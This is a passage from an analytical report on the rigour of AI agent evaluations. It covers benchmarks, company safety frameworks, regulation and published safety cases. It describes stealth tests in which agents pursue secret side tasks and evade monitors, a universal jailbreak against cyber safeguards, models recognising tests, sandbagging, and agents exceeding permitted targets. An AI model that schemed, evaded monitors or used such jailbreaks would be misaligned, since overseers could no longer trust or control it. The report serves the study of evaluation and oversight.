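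ContractBench uses a virtual clock that advances according to the rules of the simulation, so results don't depend on how quickly the model replies or how busy the network is, as they would on a real server. A seed fixes every random element of a task, such as the text of a code or the order of the files. Programs check each answer, and every run gets a trace hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its record. If two records differ anywhere, their hashes will almost certainly differ. Before admitting a task, the researchers also checked that a reference solution passed on all ten of its seeds, for a total of 330 passes across all tasks.

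Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, named the exact version of each model and ran every task three times. Of the 733 model-task pairs with repeated runs, 86.6 percent gave the same result every time. The rest varied, mostly on eight tasks with tight deadlines or rate limits. Wang and colleagues attribute this variation to the agents' choices, since the environment was fixed. That conclusion holds only if the repeated runs used the same seed. Runs also ended after 600 seconds of real time, so a slow model provider could still affect the result.

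The 86.6 percent figure is good evidence that the environment adds little noise, but weaker evidence that the agents are predictable. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each run would get the same result in all three runs about 73 percent of the time. Some of the agreement comes from models that failed nearly every task.

Simulation also makes evaluations cheap to repeat. Wang and colleagues evaluated 38 models, most of them small or inexpensive, and spent about $200 on the hosted ones. They acknowledge that the virtual clock leaves out real delays and recommend that developers also test agents in real time.

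### How METR changed its test without losing the trend

A benchmark used for several years has to change, because people find faults in its tasks and the tasks become too easy for newer models. METR, for example, replaced much of the test behind its time horizons in one step and measured the effect.

METR models the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a human expert a time *t* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

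Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent should complete half of all 4-hour tasks and 80 percent of 1-hour tasks. METR calculates an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its data, choosing first among families of related tasks, then among tasks, then among attempts. It fits the curve to each sample and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the estimates. The intervals therefore account for variation from the choice of tasks as well as chance in the runs.

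METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228, and updated 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take a human at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the times for the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI.

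The change of tasks and the change of system could each affect the scores, so METR tested them separately. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR then ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's two estimates were within 3 minutes of each other. It concluded that most of the overall change in scores came from the new tasks and from chance.

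The table gives horizons in minutes for some of the 14 models that METR measured again, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
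| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, although the one for this version of GPT-4 does not. This is only mildly reassuring, because the old intervals allow for the variation expected from an entirely different set of tasks. The two versions of the benchmark share most of their tasks, so the estimates should have been closer than the intervals suggest.

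The update also shortened the doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. METR could not remeasure all the old models, since companies had withdrawn some of them. For the full trend since 2019, it combined old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. METR published both sets of estimates, so readers can see how much of an apparent acceleration comes from the change of test.

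METR (2026) made a second correction in March, removing an extra term that had made its fitted curves too shallow. This lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. According to the same analysis, the intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. They can be wider near the limit of the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end was about three and a half times the estimate under METR's usual scoring rule.

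These intervals don't account for uncertainty about which curve to fit. In one check, METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise the model's scores, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and raised the estimate. Other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. The task lengths are also uncertain. Where METR estimated lengths instead of measuring them, it expects 80 percent of the estimates to be within a factor of four of the true value.

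Comparisons between models on the same tasks are slightly more precise than single estimates, but METR (2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. A safety case that depends on a fixed horizon needs a much larger margin than that and should name the version of the test.

Shaw (2026) published *Terminal-Bench 3.0* while its 75 tasks were still changing, and asked developers to cite the exact version with any score. Developers can update an entry by running only the new or substantially changed tasks. This saves money, but the combined score is valid only if the model has not changed since the old runs.

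### What repeatability costs

The tests that are easiest to repeat are often the least like real use. WebArena, another test of web agents, uses copies of websites that evaluators host themselves and can reset between runs. The live sites in Online-Mind2Web change their layouts, block automated visitors and go offline. Agents will meet these problems in real use, but a drop in the score from one month to the next could come from the sites or from the model. Evaluators can run both kinds of test, and if a model's score falls only on the live sites, the sites are the likelier cause.

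Publishing tasks involves a similar conflict, because outsiders can then look for faults in them, but the tasks can also end up in training data. A private set can contain many faults. METR removed or redefined 55 of the 170 original tasks in its own set, generally because they were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. HAL encrypts its trajectories to keep automated programs from collecting the answers, although anyone can download the key.

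To check whether its public tasks had distorted the results, METR recalculated them without those tasks. Most models' 50 percent time horizons changed by no more than 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and the model does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. With so few long tasks, the comparison can't show whether the model had seen the public tasks in training or is good at that kind of work.

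Repeated runs take money and time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent once on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and the cost of GAIA alone at up to $2,829 for the most expensive models. METR's evaluation of a single model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

An evaluator who can't afford to repeat every task can repeat a random sample. Running every task once and a tenth of the tasks four more times adds about 40 percent to the cost, if the sampled tasks have typical costs. The repeats give a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs, which running each task once can't provide. For HAL, the repeats would have cost around $16,000.

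Evaluators can also reduce the number of tasks they need by spreading them over several benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects that, with the same total number of tasks, using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. But a safety case usually concerns a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and tests of customer service or web browsing would add little evidence about it.

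## What company safety frameworks and public rules require

Company safety frameworks contain few rules about how to run an evaluation. They set out which abilities would make a model dangerous, what protection each calls for and who decides whether to go ahead, but mostly leave the details of measurement to the company's own staff. By contrast, anyone who enters an agent on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard has to run every task at least five times and leave the time limits unchanged. Public rules add duties to document and disclose evaluations, but the main ones in Europe and the United States don't set a number of runs either.

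### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and matches each one to protections. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must describe its model evaluations and their results, assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can continue. Evaluations therefore serve as evidence in a written argument, much as they would in a safety case.

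Anthropic's standard of evidence is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It doesn't define "strong" or attach a probability to it. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but says it can't commit to meeting it unilaterally. Its promise to delay a model until it has such an argument applies only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models.

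The policy doesn't specify a number of runs, confidence level, test environment, harness or token budget, and it doesn't require Anthropic to publish trajectories. It does address the validity of evidence at its most demanding threshold, which concerns AI that automates research. When that threshold is reached, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, so the analysis has to consider whether they have manipulated the evidence.

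Outsiders review the argument but don't have to repeat the tests. Anthropic sends external reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on, for example, whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning holds. The review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has had important information removed, or when Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, asks for it.

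Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific. One called for using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

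In the same month, Anthropic disclosed on its page of policy updates that it had sometimes fallen short of the old policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late, and the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The first two were easy to identify because the policy contained numbers, but an outsider would struggle to show that a company had failed to "match" an attacker's effort.

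The automated research threshold shows how little a decision can depend on any particular test. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. If effective scale normally grows ninefold each year, doubling the speed would make it grow 81-fold.

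*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. More runs with Mythos 5.2 would have made the system card's conclusion more certain, but could not have settled the statement to investors, which is a forecast.

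### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements in May 2026 and said then that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score at which the model has probably reached the level. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

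OpenAI wants tests with high precision and high recall, which means few false alarms and few missed dangers, but its safety framework sets no maximum for either error. The framework also has no rules on the number of runs, confidence intervals, fixed environments or publishing trajectories.

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should approximate what an attacker could get out of a model by using the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. It may have outside groups test a model when it decides that deeper testing is needed and suitable testers are available.

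In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the basis for this decision, which was a few days of internal evaluations together with expert assessments. This conclusion is much easier to support than a finding that the model has such capabilities. It also rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to act as though the danger exists if a test is too noisy or too short to rule it out. But an outsider can't predict when OpenAI will use this rule, because the framework doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to rule a capability out.

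By November, OpenAI had begun to give different ratings to models released on the same day. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". This is good practice because readers can tell which results counted towards a decision and concentrate on errors in those.

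### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April, is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind ran "early warning" evaluations, each with an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reached the critical level. The company aimed to give the model suitable tools and software in these tests, and could bring in outside evaluators if it needed their expertise.

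An alert threshold is a sensible way to deal with error because it leaves a margin. The margin has to cover noise between runs, weak elicitation, and any progress before the next test. A developer can check whether it is large enough only by estimating all three.

The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, but calls its governance section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind says its policy is to involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

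### What the companies report in practice

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. These cards describe some tests in more detail than others. Results for GPT-6 Astra from outside groups included the number of runs, such as the 499 and 10,000 behind the AISI and Apollo findings described earlier, so readers can calculate confidence intervals.

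OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports its headline agentic safety result without the number of runs, which makes the result harder to use. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra 0 percent. Even with 30 runs per model, that drop would be convincing evidence of improvement. But 30 runs without a violation would leave open a true rate of nearly 10 percent for Astra, while 3,000 would reduce the upper bound to 0.1 percent. A safety case that relied on Astra staying within its limits would need the number of runs to establish this bound.

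Results like this one also have no direct link to a capability threshold. The GPT-6 Astra system card has separate chapters on alignment and on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the tests of whether the model obeys restrictions are in the alignment chapter. The framework's three areas are all capabilities, so an agent that often exceeded its permissions would not reach High or Critical for that reason alone, however many runs established the rate.

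Anthropic's tests of behaviour feed into its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four supporting claims, based on:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular way Anthropic trained these models
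- the alignment assessment of the models themselves

Each of the four claims supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The combined conclusion is stronger than any of these, so it depends on the claims being at least partly independent. Evaluation awareness threatens that independence. If current models behave well in tests because they recognise them, earlier models may have done the same, and the first and last claims would fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

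Later figures make this limitation more pressing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

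cheema objects that Anthropic offers hardly any estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1 percent of all transcripts, and only in the 57 percent that scored below 6. If it would have misbehaved equally often in the others without recognising a test, the overall rate would be about 1.8 percent. That is a modest correction, but the assumption could easily be wrong. The scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones with the greatest opportunity for harm, in which case the true rate could be much higher. Testing the model with its awareness suppressed or increased would give better evidence than a larger number of ordinary audits.

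In the Gemini report mentioned earlier, a "solved" challenge doesn't always mean the same thing, because the number of attempts allowed varied.

A test also measures one configuration of a model, and companies now release several. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A test of how often Fable 5.1 refuses dangerous requests is weak evidence about Mythos 5.1, although the underlying network is the same.

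SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's configuration can affect test results. In one test, SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, asked several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. All the variants shared an underlying checkpoint, or saved state of the model, so the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" could have been true or false depending on the variant.

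The timetable left little room for repetition. SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received the updated variants on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio still found a weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it. Because SecureBio ran a new test rather than rerunning OpenAI's, it could find problems that OpenAI's tests had missed, but it could not show whether OpenAI's reported scores were repeatable.

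### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, and its Appendix 3 requires evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which has three parts:

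- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the setting tested and free from methodological flaws.
- **External validity:** the result can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code, methods and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them.

The last requirement is close to the second meaning of "reproducible" discussed at the start, that fresh runs give the same statistics. It is less demanding than requiring another team to reach the same conclusion with its own harness. The Code doesn't define "consistent" numerically. A developer whose agent scores 34 percent in one repeat and 37 percent in the next could reasonably call the results consistent, even though they fall on opposite sides of a 35 percent threshold.

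Other parts of the Code deal with this problem indirectly. Companies have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their tests understate what a model can do. Appendix 3 requires elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could achieve and reduces the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search.

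Companies report the results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which for an agent could be trajectories. If an agent misbehaves in 10 percent of runs, five random trajectories have a 41 percent chance of including at least one example. If it misbehaves in 1 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. Five samples can help a regulator understand how a test works, but they are far too few to check a claim that a behaviour is rare. The AI Office can request more samples.

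Much of this evidence goes to the regulator and never reaches the public. A company that publishes a short system card may therefore still have measured its uncertainty, but the public can't check whether it did.

### California's SB 53 and NIST guidance

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they use the results in deployment decisions, and how they involve third parties. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

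The law doesn't prescribe how to run an evaluation. A company's summary can comply without run counts or confidence intervals, as long as it doesn't make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework, so making specific promises exposes it to fines that it may avoid by keeping them vague.

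The document with legal force may also differ from the company's best-known policy. Anthropic handles definitions and requirements from laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to SB 53 and the EU Code.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations report measures of uncertainty, document their test sets and tools, test systems under conditions similar to those of actual use, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions tested. In January 2026, NIST issued a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST's general advice on uncertainty goes further than the text of either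 Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI gives outside evaluators more detailed advice than its framework contains. It asks them to first state what kind of claim a test should support, because the right harness depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task. | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have |
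| One model does better than another. | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| Safeguards hold up against an attack. | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

A shared harness can be fair for comparing models but badly understate what one of them can do, because it may lack a feature that the model needs to show its full ability, such as context compaction. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to include at least one baseline in Codex, since many users will run the models that way.

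The playbook illustrates the third claim with AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place throughout a long conversation. A test based only on typed prompts could have understated how much damage a skilled attacker might do with the same jailbreak.

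OpenAI recommends that reports include:

- the claim and enough detail about the tasks to show what they test
- the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the methods of elicitation and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks for problems such as reward hacking and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the score

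Where relevant, it also calls for the expected cost of each success. Suppose an attempt at a hacking task costs $10 and succeeds 2 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 50 on average, at a total cost of $500. That is within the $1,000 budget of the non-expert in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, so the 2 percent success rate alone could be falsely reassuring.

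The list doesn't include confidence intervals, so a report could follow it completely and still give a single score with no indication of how much it varies. A reader could calculate an interval from the number of attempts and their individual outcomes, but not from the total budget alone.

In a footnote, OpenAI's playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test claims about misalignment or a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. No harness is obviously the right one for these tests. For a claim about ability, evaluators can look for the best performance in any reasonable setup. A claim about tendencies concerns how often a model misbehaves across the situations it will be used in. The strongest harness may give an unrepresentative picture of that, because a harness that supports longer runs may itself change how the model behaves.

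This leaves a gap in an increasingly important part of safety cases. A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability has to rely more on safeguards and on evidence that the model won't misuse the ability on its own.

### An exercise shared between countries

Government institutes have tried to develop common methods by testing the same models together. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third such exercise, which involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants focused more on how to test agents than on how capable or safe these models were.

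In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then deliberately changed different settings, including the temperature, number of attempts, token limit, prompts and tools, so the exercise mainly measured how sensitive the results were to the setup. The institutes' summary doesn't report how closely the teams' baseline scores agreed, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether one institute can reproduce another's result.

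One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, and changing one tool or prompt had no significant effect on the overall success rate. The participants acknowledge that they had limited statistical power, so they may have missed small effects.

The environment caused more trouble, with models encountering bugs in their virtual machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. If an agent failed 60 percent of its tasks and encountered bugs on 40 percent of those, fixing the bugs could raise its score by up to 24 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller, because the tasks could still be solved in other ways. The participants suggest checking that every task is possible and considering whether to exclude those that repeatedly fail because of the environment.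 Excluding them avoids mistaking environment failures for a model's inability, but repairing and rerunning them is safer when arguing that a model lacks a capability, since those tasks may be the ones that matter most.

Singapore led the other part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That part used about 1,500 tasks and nine languages, with two models as agents and two others as judges. Participants translated the tasks and tools into their own languages and checked the judges' verdicts. France and South Korea also tried different temperatures, models and judge prompts.

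The two judges disagreed with human annotators about 23 and 28 percent of the time on average. In most languages they were more lenient than the annotators because they missed details and inconsistencies in what the agents had done. But the Sonnet judge in the MM-ToolSandBox study was too strict, so evaluators can't assume which way a judge will err, and they have to check its ratings against people's in each language as well as for each kind of task.

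The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other. An earlier exercise with ordinary conversations had pass rates of up to about 99 percent. The gap suggests that good results in conversation are a poor guide to an agent's safety, though it doesn't measure the effect of giving a model tools, because the models and topics also differed between the exercises.

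### The seven points compared

The table compares two company frameworks with the EU Code, SB 53 and OpenAI's playbook. "None" means the document sets no requirement on the point.

| Point | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | None | None | No minimum | None | Report attempts and retries |
| Uncertainty | "Strong argument", with no figure | Scores are lower bounds; no intervals | Safety margin, with no figure | None | No intervals |
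| Fixed environment | None | None | Same conditions should give consistent results | None | Fixed tasks and scoring for comparisons |
| Harness and budget | None | Best available harness and strongest settings | Match realistic attackers and uses | None | Report both in detail |
| Trajectories | None | None | At least five random samples per evaluation, for the regulator | None | OpenAI shares reasoning records where needed |
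| Validity checks | Consider manipulation by AI, at one threshold | Use a version that rarely refuses | Avoid flawed methods and deception by the model | None | Report checks and corrections |
| Reruns by outsiders | Review of some reports; no reruns | Outside tests in some cases; no reruns | Outside tests, with exceptions; no compulsory reruns | Disclose outsiders' involvement | Advice for outside tests; no reruns |

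Companies have good reasons to keep numbers out of a framework. Anthropic argues that specific methods go out of date. The token limit in the joint exercise was about enough for the models tested, but AISI's estimates, given earlier, show that a test with that limit would badly understate what the best recent models can do. A framework that had fixed this limit would now require a misleading test. Different risks also need different numbers of runs, and describing a test in detail can help a model or its developer prepare for it.

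Some reasons for keeping the wording general are less reassuring. SB 53 may discourage specific promises by making a company liable for breaking them. General wording also makes it easier for a company to release a model on weak evidence when competitors are close behind, and harder for anyone to prove that the company broke its own rules.

The argument about outdated methods applies to tasks, harnesses and budgets, but much less to reporting. A framework could require the company to give the number of runs behind every rate, disclose how it scored runs that involved cheating or refusals, and compare the unfavourable end of the confidence interval with the threshold. The company could replace its tests without changing these rules.

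## How reviewers have weighed interactive evaluations in published safety arguments

Company frameworks give little detail on how strong the evidence for a safety argument must be, so much depends on how reviewers judge the finished argument. Two developers have published arguments in enough detail for outsiders to examine. Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a team of outside specialists reviewed in April 2026. Anthropic has published several reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed two of them and part of a third. Most of the reviewers' objections concerned the step from an evaluation result to a claim about deployment, and neither group objected much to the number of runs.

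### How strongly a result supports a claim

A result supports a claim if it would be more expected with the claim true than with the claim false. Confirmation theory, the study of how evidence bears on hypotheses, compares the two probabilities, often as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false).

As with the clean records discussed earlier, the reviewer multiplies the odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

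All the numbers in the example below are invented. A model fails most of a set of agent tests, and the reviewer starts with even odds on each of two claims.

| Claim | Chance of so low a score if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do tasks like those in the test. | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment. | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

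The same score is good evidence that the model can't do such tasks but weak evidence that it wouldn't be dangerous in deployment. A model that could do the tasks would seldom fail them through bad luck (15 percent). But a model that is dangerous in deployment might often fail them (60 percent), because the test leaves out tools or documents it would have there. More runs could lower the 15 percent but would hardly change the 60 percent. A second test with the same omissions would also add little, so the reviewer shouldn't multiply by 1.5 again.

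### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that current models could not cause severe harm even if they were misaligned. To do so by scheming, they say, a model would need both "basic" situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances well enough to make use of them, and stealth comparable to that of the top 5 percent of people. They justify the second requirement by arguing that ordinary oversight, such as code review, has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. They therefore need to show only that a model lacks one of the two abilities.

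The researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, an agent under some form of oversight has an official task and a secret side task. In the awareness tests, it works on a simulated Linux computer and has to discover and remove an unexplained restriction, such as a disabled database tool, to finish its task. The instructions tell the model to be stealthy or break rules where necessary, so the tests measure what it can do rather than what it tends to do.

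A model passes a stealth test if it outperforms the better half of the people who tried it, and an awareness test if it succeeds in more than 20 percent of attempts. The safety case holds as long as the model passes fewer than four stealth tests or fewer than nine awareness tests. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth results. The researchers ran most tests 50 times per model, but the hiring test needed human participants and had 109 sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

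| Stealth test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human sample | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal assistant secretly tries to make its user miss a meeting | 18.0 points out of 100 | 5 | No |
| An adviser secretly steers a hiring decision | 43.1% success | 34 | Yes |
| A customer support agent can gain by breaking rules | 39.4% of the maximum score | 5 | No |
| An email assistant works under an imperfect monitor | 15.5% success | 18 | No |
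| An email assistant works under a monitor that checks only some emails | 35.4% success | 7 | Yes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the eleven situational awareness tests, with success rates of 41 and 22 percent. It succeeded in 18 percent of attempts at a third test and never succeeded at the other eight. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, passed three.

Chance does not plausibly explain these results. To pass nine tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to exceed 20 percent on at least six of the eight where it scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail 50 times in a row only about once in 70,000. The results of 18 and 22 percent are close enough to the cutoff that another set of runs might produce one pass or three, still below the limit of nine. Phuong and colleagues call the exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary but show that moderate changes to them wouldn't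 alter the conclusion.

The human baselines are much less precise. A random group of five people has only a 23 percent chance of including anyone from the top 5 percent, so the researchers compared models with the better half of the participants instead. This makes the stealth tests easier for models to pass, which is a cautious choice for an inability argument.

There are better reasons to doubt that the results carry over to deployment. When the researchers told agents about the relevant settings on the computer, the agents succeeded far more often on the awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness, not the skill to act on it. But it also suggests that a model in deployment could get the missing information from an ordinary document or instruction. The researchers also took no measures against sandbagging.

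The conclusion is also meant to cover a model's immediate successors, which is risky, as results for related models show. On the meeting test, Deep Think scored 65 points, against 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an average of 76 for the better human participants. Deep Think scored zero on the partly monitored email test, but its confidence interval extends to 28 percent. That interval is what ten attempts would give, while 50 would lower the upper limit to about 7 percent, so this zero is weaker evidence than the zeros for other models.

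### How doubts pass up to the main claim

How much a doubt about one part of a safety argument weakens the whole depends on the argument's structure. Google DeepMind's argument rests on the premise that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and on evidence that the model lacks at least one of them. The argument therefore still works if only one of the two inability claims is wrong, but it fails if both are wrong or if the premise is false.

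Suppose a reviewer sees a 10 percent chance that the premise is false and a 20 percent chance that each inability claim is false (these numbers are also invented). If the doubts are independent, there is a 4 percent chance that both inability claims are false, and the reviewer's confidence in the argument is 0.90 × 0.96, or about 86 percent. If a single flaw, such as sandbagging, would make both claims false together, confidence falls to 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent. Perfect tests could raise it only to 90 percent, because they would not reduce the doubt about the premise. The remaining 10 percent is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of a catastrophe.

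More runs would fix neither a shared flaw nor a false premise, so reviewers have to look for both.

### The external review

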